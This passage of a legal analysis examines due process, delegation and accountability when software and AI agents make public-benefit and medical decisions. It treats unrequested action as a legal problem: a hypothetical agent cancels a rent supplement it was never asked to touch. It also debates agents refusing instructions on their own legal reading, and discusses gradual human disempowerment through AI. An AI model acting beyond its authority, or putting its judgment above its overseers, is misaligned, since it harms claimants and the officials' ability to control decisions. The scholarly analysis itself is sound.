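The agency in *Heckler v. Campbell* had published its disability grid as a regulation that people could comment on and challenge, but the disabled people in Arkansas learned about their tiers only when their care hours fell.

### Citron's technological due process

Danielle Citron's 2008 article, which reported the 900 incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system, proposed changes to hearings and rulemaking. Programs would keep an audit trail of the facts and rules that produced each decision, and agencies would use that trail to write a proper notice. Hearing officers would learn how computers make errors and would have to explain in detail why they relied on a program's output. Agencies would publish their code and test it against realistic cases before using it.

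Citron also proposed changing the *Mathews* balance. A court deciding whether to pay for an expert would count everyone affected by the same fault, so the $20,000 in the care budget example would look reasonable. This is the most useful part of the proposal because it changes how judges treat a repeated error while letting them keep the existing test.

An audit trail would have helped the man with the casual job. It could show that the program counted the 400 dollars by payment date, which would let a lawyer argue that the statute counts wages when he earns them. It would help less with a program that uses thousands of numerical weights fitted to past cases, because even a complete record of the weights would not explain the decision to him. Published code could also help people evade a fraud check. Better training for hearing officers would have helped little in Idaho, where they had no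 power to raise a budget even if they found a mistake.

Notice and hearings also catch errors only if somebody objects. Publishing and testing the system's code could catch them earlier, but only if the testers know what the law requires.

### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure whether their systems work, before adopting them and continuously afterwards. Their legal argument starts from the second *Mathews* factor, which requires a judge to consider the risk of a wrongful decision. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot say what that risk is. They conclude that using AI to decide benefits without evaluating it probably violates due process.

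Agencies would test and monitor software more closely when its errors could do more harm. A tool that reads scanned documents might need a basic accuracy test and occasional spot checks, while software that decides claims might need a field experiment and regular human review of its decisions. Agencies would compare the software with the officials it replaces and measure delay and how well claimants understand the process.

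The US tax agency has also measured the accuracy of answers given on its telephone help line. Government auditors tested the line in 1978 and found that about 87 percent of answers were correct. The agency began making its own test calls in 1988, and by 2023 it reported that about 90 percent of its tax law answers were correct. In 1989 it tried software that told staff which questions to ask. Accuracy appeared to rise by 21 percent, but auditors found that the agency had not checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the agency had done more testing.

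Ho and colleagues accept that no existing law expressly requires the full evaluation they propose, which includes a comparison against human staff. They also acknowledge that if the duty applied only to software, an agency might keep a bad manual system to avoid the work. Manual systems can be very bad. In 2023, officials handled nearly half of all food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal judge found that Missouri was denying people food assistance for missing interviews that its understaffed offices made almost impossible to arrange. The judge ordered the state to report its telephone waiting times and the share of denials caused by missed interviews.

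That order, like the one in Idaho, suggests that courts can require measurement after finding a violation. A duty to measure before anyone sues would be new. Judges would have to decide what counts as a sufficient test, which many have little training to do, and agencies testing their own software would have an incentive to choose easy cases.

Some benefit decisions, such as how many hours of care somebody needs, also have no easily checked answer, as with asylum decisions. Even if evaluation shows that a program decides 97 percent of cases correctly, an agency may cite that figure against someone in the other 3 percent. Ho and colleagues intend evaluation to reduce the number of wrong decisions, but people who still receive one would need a notice and a hearing.

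### Medicare and immigration cases in 2025

Some recent challenges have relied on grounds other than due process, such as breach of contract. Private insurers run many plans under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families alleged that an insurer had used a program, nH Predict, to cut short payment for nursing care. The insurer says that the program does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. The plan documents described doctors and clinical staff making the decisions, so the families could argue that the insurer had broken its promise by relying on software. Their case therefore raises the question of who may decide, which due process cases usually do not address.

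Courts responded much faster to a mass check of foreign students in spring 2025. Immigration officials ran about 1.3 million students' names through a criminal records database and got roughly 6,400 matches. They then ended the official records showing students' lawful status, in some cases over charges that prosecutors had dropped. Federal judges in many states issued temporary orders in the students' favour. Most found that officials had probably broken immigration regulations or acted arbitrarily, though some also relied on the fact that students had no notice or chance to respond. The government began to restore the records in late April. The students benefited from a clear legal limit on when officials could end their status, and many found lawyers within days.

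### People with no protected interest

Due process protects only people who have life, liberty or property at stake. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles a person to it. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court repeated that a benefit is not property if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion.

The constitution offers less protection when a decision depends more on individual judgment. The provision for the man with the hospital debt reads "The Secretary may grant a benefit", so an American court could hold that he has no property interest and no constitutional right to a hearing. He is also applying for the first time, and the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether applicants have the same protection as people who already receive a benefit, although several lower courts have held that they can. If the Secretary replaced this discretion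 with the points table, his neighbour with 80 points would have a much stronger claim to a hearing, because the rules would entitle her to payment.

### Harms that end before a ruling

People whose loss is already over face another obstacle. States are generally immune from federal lawsuits that seek money for past wrongs, but federal judges can order state officials to stop a continuing violation, so claimants have to show that theirs has not ended. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed three people in Arkansas to pursue claims about inadequate notice and appeals. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court of Appeals* (2022), they had received 30 to 33 hours of care a week until the state introduced a new assessment system, which cut off one of them entirely and greatly reduced the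 others' hours.

In August 2025, however, the same court ruled against the claimant in *Filyaw v. Corsi*. Gillian Filyaw had lost her health cover under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and said that Nebraska's letter had not given her the notice that due process requires. According to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*, the court held that she had not alleged a continuing violation, so the state's immunity barred her claim. Her lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that she was still without cover that the state had unlawfully taken away, and that six other federal appeals courts would have let her sue.

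The ruling concerned a notice, and its reasoning would also apply to a notice written by software. A program can end thousands of people's coverage in one night, and each letter may then count as a completed event. If the state restores coverage to anyone who sues, a judge may have nothing left to order for that person. New York City, for example, restored Juan DeJesus's payments the day after he filed his complaint. Officials sued individually for damages can raise qualified immunity, as they did in *Cahoo*. A claim under a state constitution, like Bauserman's, is available only where that state's courts allow it.

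## What delegation law means for AI agents

The programs in Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan each did one job at a predetermined point in the process. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as databases or email. A manager can tell an agent to clear the week's benefit claims and leave it to work out how. Courts have hardly begun to deal with official decisions that agents produce, and much of the law on them must therefore be inferred from older rules about officials, contractors and simpler software.

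### Technical permission and legal authority

An AI agent whose account has write access to a claims database can change a claim from "open" to "refused". Write access is a technical permission that the database administrator can grant. It does not give the agent legal authority to refuse the claim, which comes from a statute, an instrument of delegation or an authorising provision.

People often have access to a system without the legal authority to make decisions in it, or the reverse. A database contractor can change any claim in the system but may not lawfully decide one. A team leader whose account stopped working while she was on leave still holds her delegation and could sign a refusal on paper.

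Legal delegation is easy to confuse with what engineers call "delegated access", in which a program acts with some of a user's permissions. The program usually does this with a token, a string of characters that works as a temporary pass. A team leader who decides claims as a delegate can give an agent such a token by clicking "allow". Under settled Australian principles, her click transfers no statutory power, because she is only a delegate herself. But the database may record everything the agent does with the token under her name, so the file could show that she refused a claim she has never seen.

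### One claim in the benefits office

Suppose the welfare department gives an agent the claim of the man with 7,000 dollars and a hospital debt. The statute still reads, "The Secretary may grant a benefit to a person if satisfied that the person is in need." The agent collects his bank statements and the hospital bill, writes a summary and sends it to a second agent, which assesses whether he is in need. The second agent returns "not in need". The first agent then changes his file to "refused" and sends him a letter.

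| Step | Legal character | Who needs authority | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Preparation, unless it involves compelling someone to hand over documents | Nobody, for papers the man supplies; an authorised officer, for a compulsory notice to his bank | The documents collected and any notices sent |
| Assessing need | A recommendation, if somebody else still decides | Nobody, on the same condition | The summary the second agent received, its answer and the software version |
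| Changing the file to "refused" | The decision | The Secretary, a delegate, an authorised officer, or a program covered by an authorising provision | The instrument or arrangement in force that day, and a log of who or what settled the outcome |
| Sending the letter | Notice of the decision | Nobody beyond the person who decided | A copy of the letter and the time it went out |

The first two rows rest on settled law, since courts have long let decision-makers rely on others to gather facts and advise. Placing the decision at the third step is an inference, made because the claim stops being open then and an officer who wanted a different result would have to act earlier. An Australian court applying *Bond* would probably treat the assessment as a step towards the decision, although in practice the assessment settles the claim if the first agent always follows it.

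The third step can produce the same database entry, such as "refused, 10:14", whether or not it is lawful. An officer with a delegation might read the hospital bill and press "refuse" herself. A program might instead refuse without anyone reading the bill, under a provision that authorises its use and a deeming clause that treats the refusal as the Secretary's. If there is neither an officer nor such a provision, under *Pintarich* there may be no decision at all.

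A department could easily fix this by storing the legal basis next to each outcome, such as the number of the delegation or the date of the arrangement. Each entry should be generated by the event it describes. If the agent fills in "decided by J. Smith" for every claim because the field will not accept a blank, the record is not evidence that J. Smith decided any of them.

### An agent that chooses its own steps

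A lawyer can read an ordinary program's specification before launch and list the decisions the program will make. An agent's steps depend on what it finds as it works on a case. While working on the man's claim, it might find that he also receives a rent supplement, calculate that 7,000 dollars is over the supplement's savings limit, and cancel the supplement without being told to. Cancelling a supplement is a separate decision under a different section, perhaps with its own test and a notice period.

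Whether the cancellation has any legal basis depends on the authorising provision. A closed list like the one in Australia's law on SMS sender names would not cover it. Section 6A of the social security law might, because it applies to any social security decision the Secretary may make, but it also requires the programs to run under the Secretary's control. The man's lawyer could argue that a program nobody expected to touch the supplement was not under anyone's control when it did. The department would reply that control means being able to stop the program and correct it. The argument is untested, but the department's reading seems more natural for a clause parliament wrote in 2001 with simple programs in mind.

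Other countries' laws are stricter. Finland requires people to write a program's rules in advance, which probably excludes an agent that works out its own test for need. The French Constitutional Council requires an authority to be able to explain the processing in detail, which would be hard if the agent followed different steps for each claimant.

Those different routes can also be unfair. The agent may write to the hospital in one man's case and stop at the bank statement in another's, so two people with the same debt can get different answers even though the department applied the same rule to both. The law on fettering is little help because it applies to officials who are too rigid. The second man would do better to argue that the decision left out something the statute made relevant.

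Technical permissions can help enforce the legal limits. The department could let the agent's account write only "draft refusal" and reserve "refused" for the accounts of officers who hold a delegation. It could also block the agent from the rent supplement altogether. An agent cannot exceed anyone's authority by changing a record it cannot write to, even if its plan calls for the change. The weak point is then the officer, who may approve 200 drafts in a morning without properly considering each one.

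### Agents that hand work to other agents

Human officials also rely on each other's summaries, and a decision can be invalid if a summary leaves out something important. A chain of agents produces many more summaries, possibly without a person reading any of them.

Suppose a claim goes through four handovers, and each has a 5 percent chance of dropping the hospital debt from the summary. If the failures are independent, the debt will be missing from the final summary in about 19 percent of cases (1 − 0.95⁴). Agents built on the same model may tend to drop the same kinds of fact, which would reduce the total number of losses but concentrate them among the same kinds of claimant. The last agent could apply the statute perfectly and still decide the claim wrongly, because the summary describes a man with 7,000 dollars and no debts. Giving that agent the original documents along with the summary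 would remove much of the risk.

The second agent may also belong to somebody else. If a contractor runs the assessment on its own servers and changes the model when it likes, an Australian department would struggle to show that the program was under the Secretary's control. In the United States, a court could treat the contractor's agent as the agency's tool or treat its use as a transfer of power to an outsider. The D.C. Circuit requires affirmative evidence that Congress agreed to such a transfer. Coglianese and Lehr's point that algorithms have no business interests of their own is less persuasive when a company with such interests runs the algorithm.

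Each handover makes it harder to prove how a decision was made. The department's log may show only that it sent a question and received "not in need" 40 seconds later, while the contractor holds the record of what happened in between. A third agent, which the contractor's agent called for help with the bank statements, may appear in neither log. A department that wants to defend its decisions therefore needs every system to use the same case number for a claim, and a contract that entitles it to the records.

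### Software that binds a company

Private law has dealt with commitments made by machines for much longer. It also uses "agent" as a legal term, with a different meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, describes agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under that other's control, with the consent of both. Only persons, including companies, can be agents. The *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. It owes its user no legal duty of loyalty, and nobody can sue it.

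Software can still make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. If a company tells its purchasing software to order five boxes of paper and it orders 500, the company may well have to pay. The Act lets a person undo a mistake they made when dealing with someone else's program if the program gave them no chance to correct it, but that rule covers the person's own mistakes, not those of their software. The drafters foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to work out the consequences.

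*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows one way a court can decide what a party knew when a program made the contract. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, let B2C2's trading program sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that the price was a mistake. The program could not know anything, so the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at its programmer's state of mind, found no such knowledge and ruled against Quoine.

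This method would only weakly support a welfare department's claim that the official who approved its agent was "satisfied" on the Secretary's behalf. The Singapore judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its author had in a sense decided each trade beforehand. An official who approves an agent has not decided beforehand how it will assess one man's hospital bill.

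In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A linked page on the same site correctly stated that the airline gave no reduction after travel. Air Canada refused his claim and, according to the tribunal, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had been negligent in letting the chatbot give inaccurate information, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada was therefore liable for a statement that none of its employees had approved, whereas in *Pintarich* the tax office was not bound by a letter because its officer had not reached the conclusion stated in it.

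*Moffatt* comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court, but its result follows from ordinary principles. In private law, the question is what the customer could reasonably rely on. In public law, it also matters whether the official had the power to do what the letter promised, and an agency generally cannot gain a power by mistakenly claiming to have it. If an agent wrongly emailed the man that his benefit was approved, he might have a claim for money he lost by relying on the email, but that claim would not give him a right to the benefit itself.

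### Utah's prescribing agreements

In the US state of Utah, an AI system run by the company Nolla Health now prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne that is not severe. The law normally allows only licensed people to write prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review the system's work in three stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the second-stage reviews take place daily and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

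The legal basis is a 12-month contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Nolla's two companies. It grants "regulatory mitigation", meaning the state relaxes certain rules for one company, and only for the services in that company's proposal. All other federal, state and local law still applies, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the profession's regulator must also sign, and that the two agencies can adjust how a rule applies to one participant but cannot rewrite the rule.

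An earlier contract shows what such a waiver can contain. In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company to use its AI to "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription". The Division promises not to take enforcement action for unlawful conduct over those renewals. It also will not enforce a list of rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against the doctor named on the prescription, if the doctor relied on the AI, served only as the named prescriber, and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

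This fits awkwardly with the office's public assurances that a licensed physician is the "prescriber of record" for every prescription, that an accountable practitioner is behind every order, and that the agreements leave practitioners' licensing standards unchanged. The standards remain, but the Doctronic agreement suspends the licensing division's enforcement of several of them against a doctor who only lends their name. Patients can still sue, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself, so accountability depends mainly on the courts.

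The waiver also differs in legal effect from an Australian authorising provision such as section 6A, which gives a program's decision the force of the Secretary's. The waiver is one division's promise not to enforce its own rules, and it does not bind federal regulators. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal approval before the pilot began.

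On the five-stage scale, Nolla's system starts at stage 2 or 3 and moves to stage 4 after 100 patients. A daily review can stop a treatment after the patient has used it for a day, which is often soon enough for an acne cream. A weekly sample protects an individual patient much less. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a week, 10 of them wrong, and a physician checks 50 at random. There is only about a 40 percent chance that the sample includes any of the 10. Sampling over several weeks can reveal that the system has a fault, but doctors will never see most of the wrong prescriptions.

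The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. The system can choose only from treatment pathways that the state approved beforehand, which limits how bad a wrong answer can be. Utah has in effect let the system choose from a short list of options, which is far safer than giving it a general power to prescribe.

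Doctronic has moved more slowly. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) followed the next day. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the board wanted the programme suspended because it believed renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state kept the pilot but tightened its conditions. Doctronic could originally move beyond full physician review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines and the office's approval. In November, more than a year after Doctronic signed its agreement, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

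Utah may soon replace these individual agreements with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation, published by the office on 24 November, that would define "meaningful review". A licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that would not count: spot checks, review after the patient already has the result, checking only that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, letting outputs take effect by default unless someone objects, and review by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the output.

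By this standard, Nolla's second and third stages contain no meaningful review, although they could continue under the agreement that the draft would require for such systems. The list is more exact than anything in Article 22 of the GDPR or the UK's new articles. The welfare department whose officers have six minutes for each claim would also fail the standard, if a legislature ever applied it to benefits.

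Under the draft, if a system acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, the people who control it would count as health care providers, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Control includes the "authority or practical ability" to set up, steer, limit or switch off the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Liability would depend on practical control, regardless of who holds the licence. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital might be liable merely for adjusting the settings. The proposal has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as open to change.

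### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella began as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders to keep them free of corruption. News reports described it as the first AI minister.

The president's decree on the cabinet only made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. It gave the software no power. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament nevertheless asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees, arguing that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution or existing law.

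Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's request by a majority on 8 October 2026, after considering the case from written documents in May, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the Court found the provisions had no independent constitutional effect and set no rule it could review. The case also involved no actual office-holder whose eligibility the judges could examine. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) summarises the result in its headline as no new ministry. The Court published its final decision on 9 November, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*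 (2026).

The government won because the decrees gave Diella no powers, and they remain in force. The Court added that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. The case did not involve a contract, but it follows that Diella cannot award a tender in its own name. An official of the public body buying the goods has to sign, and must have the power to do so under procurement law.

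The ruling does not change who controls the decisions in practice. If Diella ranked the bids and officials always signed for the top one, every signature would be valid on its face, but the software's operators would be choosing the winners. Operators can also be corrupt. In December 2025, prosecutors accused the two most senior officials of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. A bidder who loses to a rigged ranking needs to see how the software produced it, and a ruling about who is a minister does not help with that.

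### Kolt and the limits of agency law

Several scholars have asked what should govern AI agents where these older rules don't apply. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the problems people face when they have someone else act for them. The helper knows more about the work, has to use some judgment, may have other loyalties and may pass the work on. Economists and lawyers usually recommend paying for good results, monitoring the work and punishing disloyalty. Kolt argues that these remedies may fail with AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and who work too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary supervision. He calls for new technical and legal arrangements based on inclusivity, visibility and liability.

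Visibility means, for example, that outsiders can identify an agent, find out who is behind it and reconstruct what it did. This would help the man with the hospital debt, whose main difficulty is evidence. Where one company runs one chatbot, as in *Moffatt*, the agency comparison may add little, since the law already treats software as an instrument and holds its user responsible. The comparison is more useful for a chain of agents from three suppliers, where "the user" is no longer obvious and Kolt's question about who may pass on which tasks becomes a practical one.

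Government guidance is moving in the same direction, mostly in technical terms. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, give it a traceable identity, and require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The US standards agency NIST asked in a February 2026 concept paper how organisations should identify agents, control their access and link their actions to a responsible person. The UK's ICO stressed in a January report that organisations using agents remain responsible for complying with data protection law.

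These measures are sensible, but they cannot authorise a decision. An agency could follow the Singapore framework fully, with traceable identities and careful approval points, and still have no statute that lets software refuse a claim. Before applying the framework, a lawyer therefore needs to match each action the agent can take with the legal power it would exercise.

### Agents that refuse unlawful instructions

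In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse orders that would break them. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally and will break the law when told to. Threats of punishment deter human subordinates but do not deter software. They think law-following design matters most where agents exercise government power. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons.

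The case for refusal is strongest where the law is clear. An agent that refused to cancel benefits without the required notice would protect thousands of people who would never have sued. It would also do the work of officials who object to such instructions, a role that automation removes.

Robodebt shows the difficulty, because the official position disregarded early legal doubts about averaging. An agent that followed the official position would have sent the letters, while one that followed its own reading of the statute would have correctly stopped the scheme. But the second agent could just as easily misread another statute and block payments that parliament intended. Whether it was right or wrong, whoever trained it to interpret the law would have practical control over a question that belongs to officials and finally to courts. A more modest design would have the agent stop when the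 law is doubtful and send the question to a named lawyer, with a record that the department could not leave in draft.

### Losing influence without losing office

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work and carry out orders. This dependence is a check on government that no constitution mentions, and it weakens as AI takes over the work. If a welfare department replaces 5,000 claims officers with AI agents and a dozen engineers, far fewer people can question an instruction, leak it or refuse to apply it.

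Human staff are arguably a weak safeguard. Officers applied Robodebt's averages for years, and the acting head of the National Endowment for the Humanities objected to cancelling grants but then gave way. People would also keep their votes, courts and property whatever software a department uses, and Australian senators have responded to the aged care algorithm as voters might hope. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters, judges and senators may also come to rely on AI for information and advice, so the influences that normally correct each other would weaken together.

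Cases about welfare debts and acne cream cannot confirm this forecast. But delegation law would be a poor way to detect the process if it happened. Each statute could still name a Secretary, each deeming clause could still attribute the system's output to that Secretary, and a court that asked who held the power would always find the right person in office.
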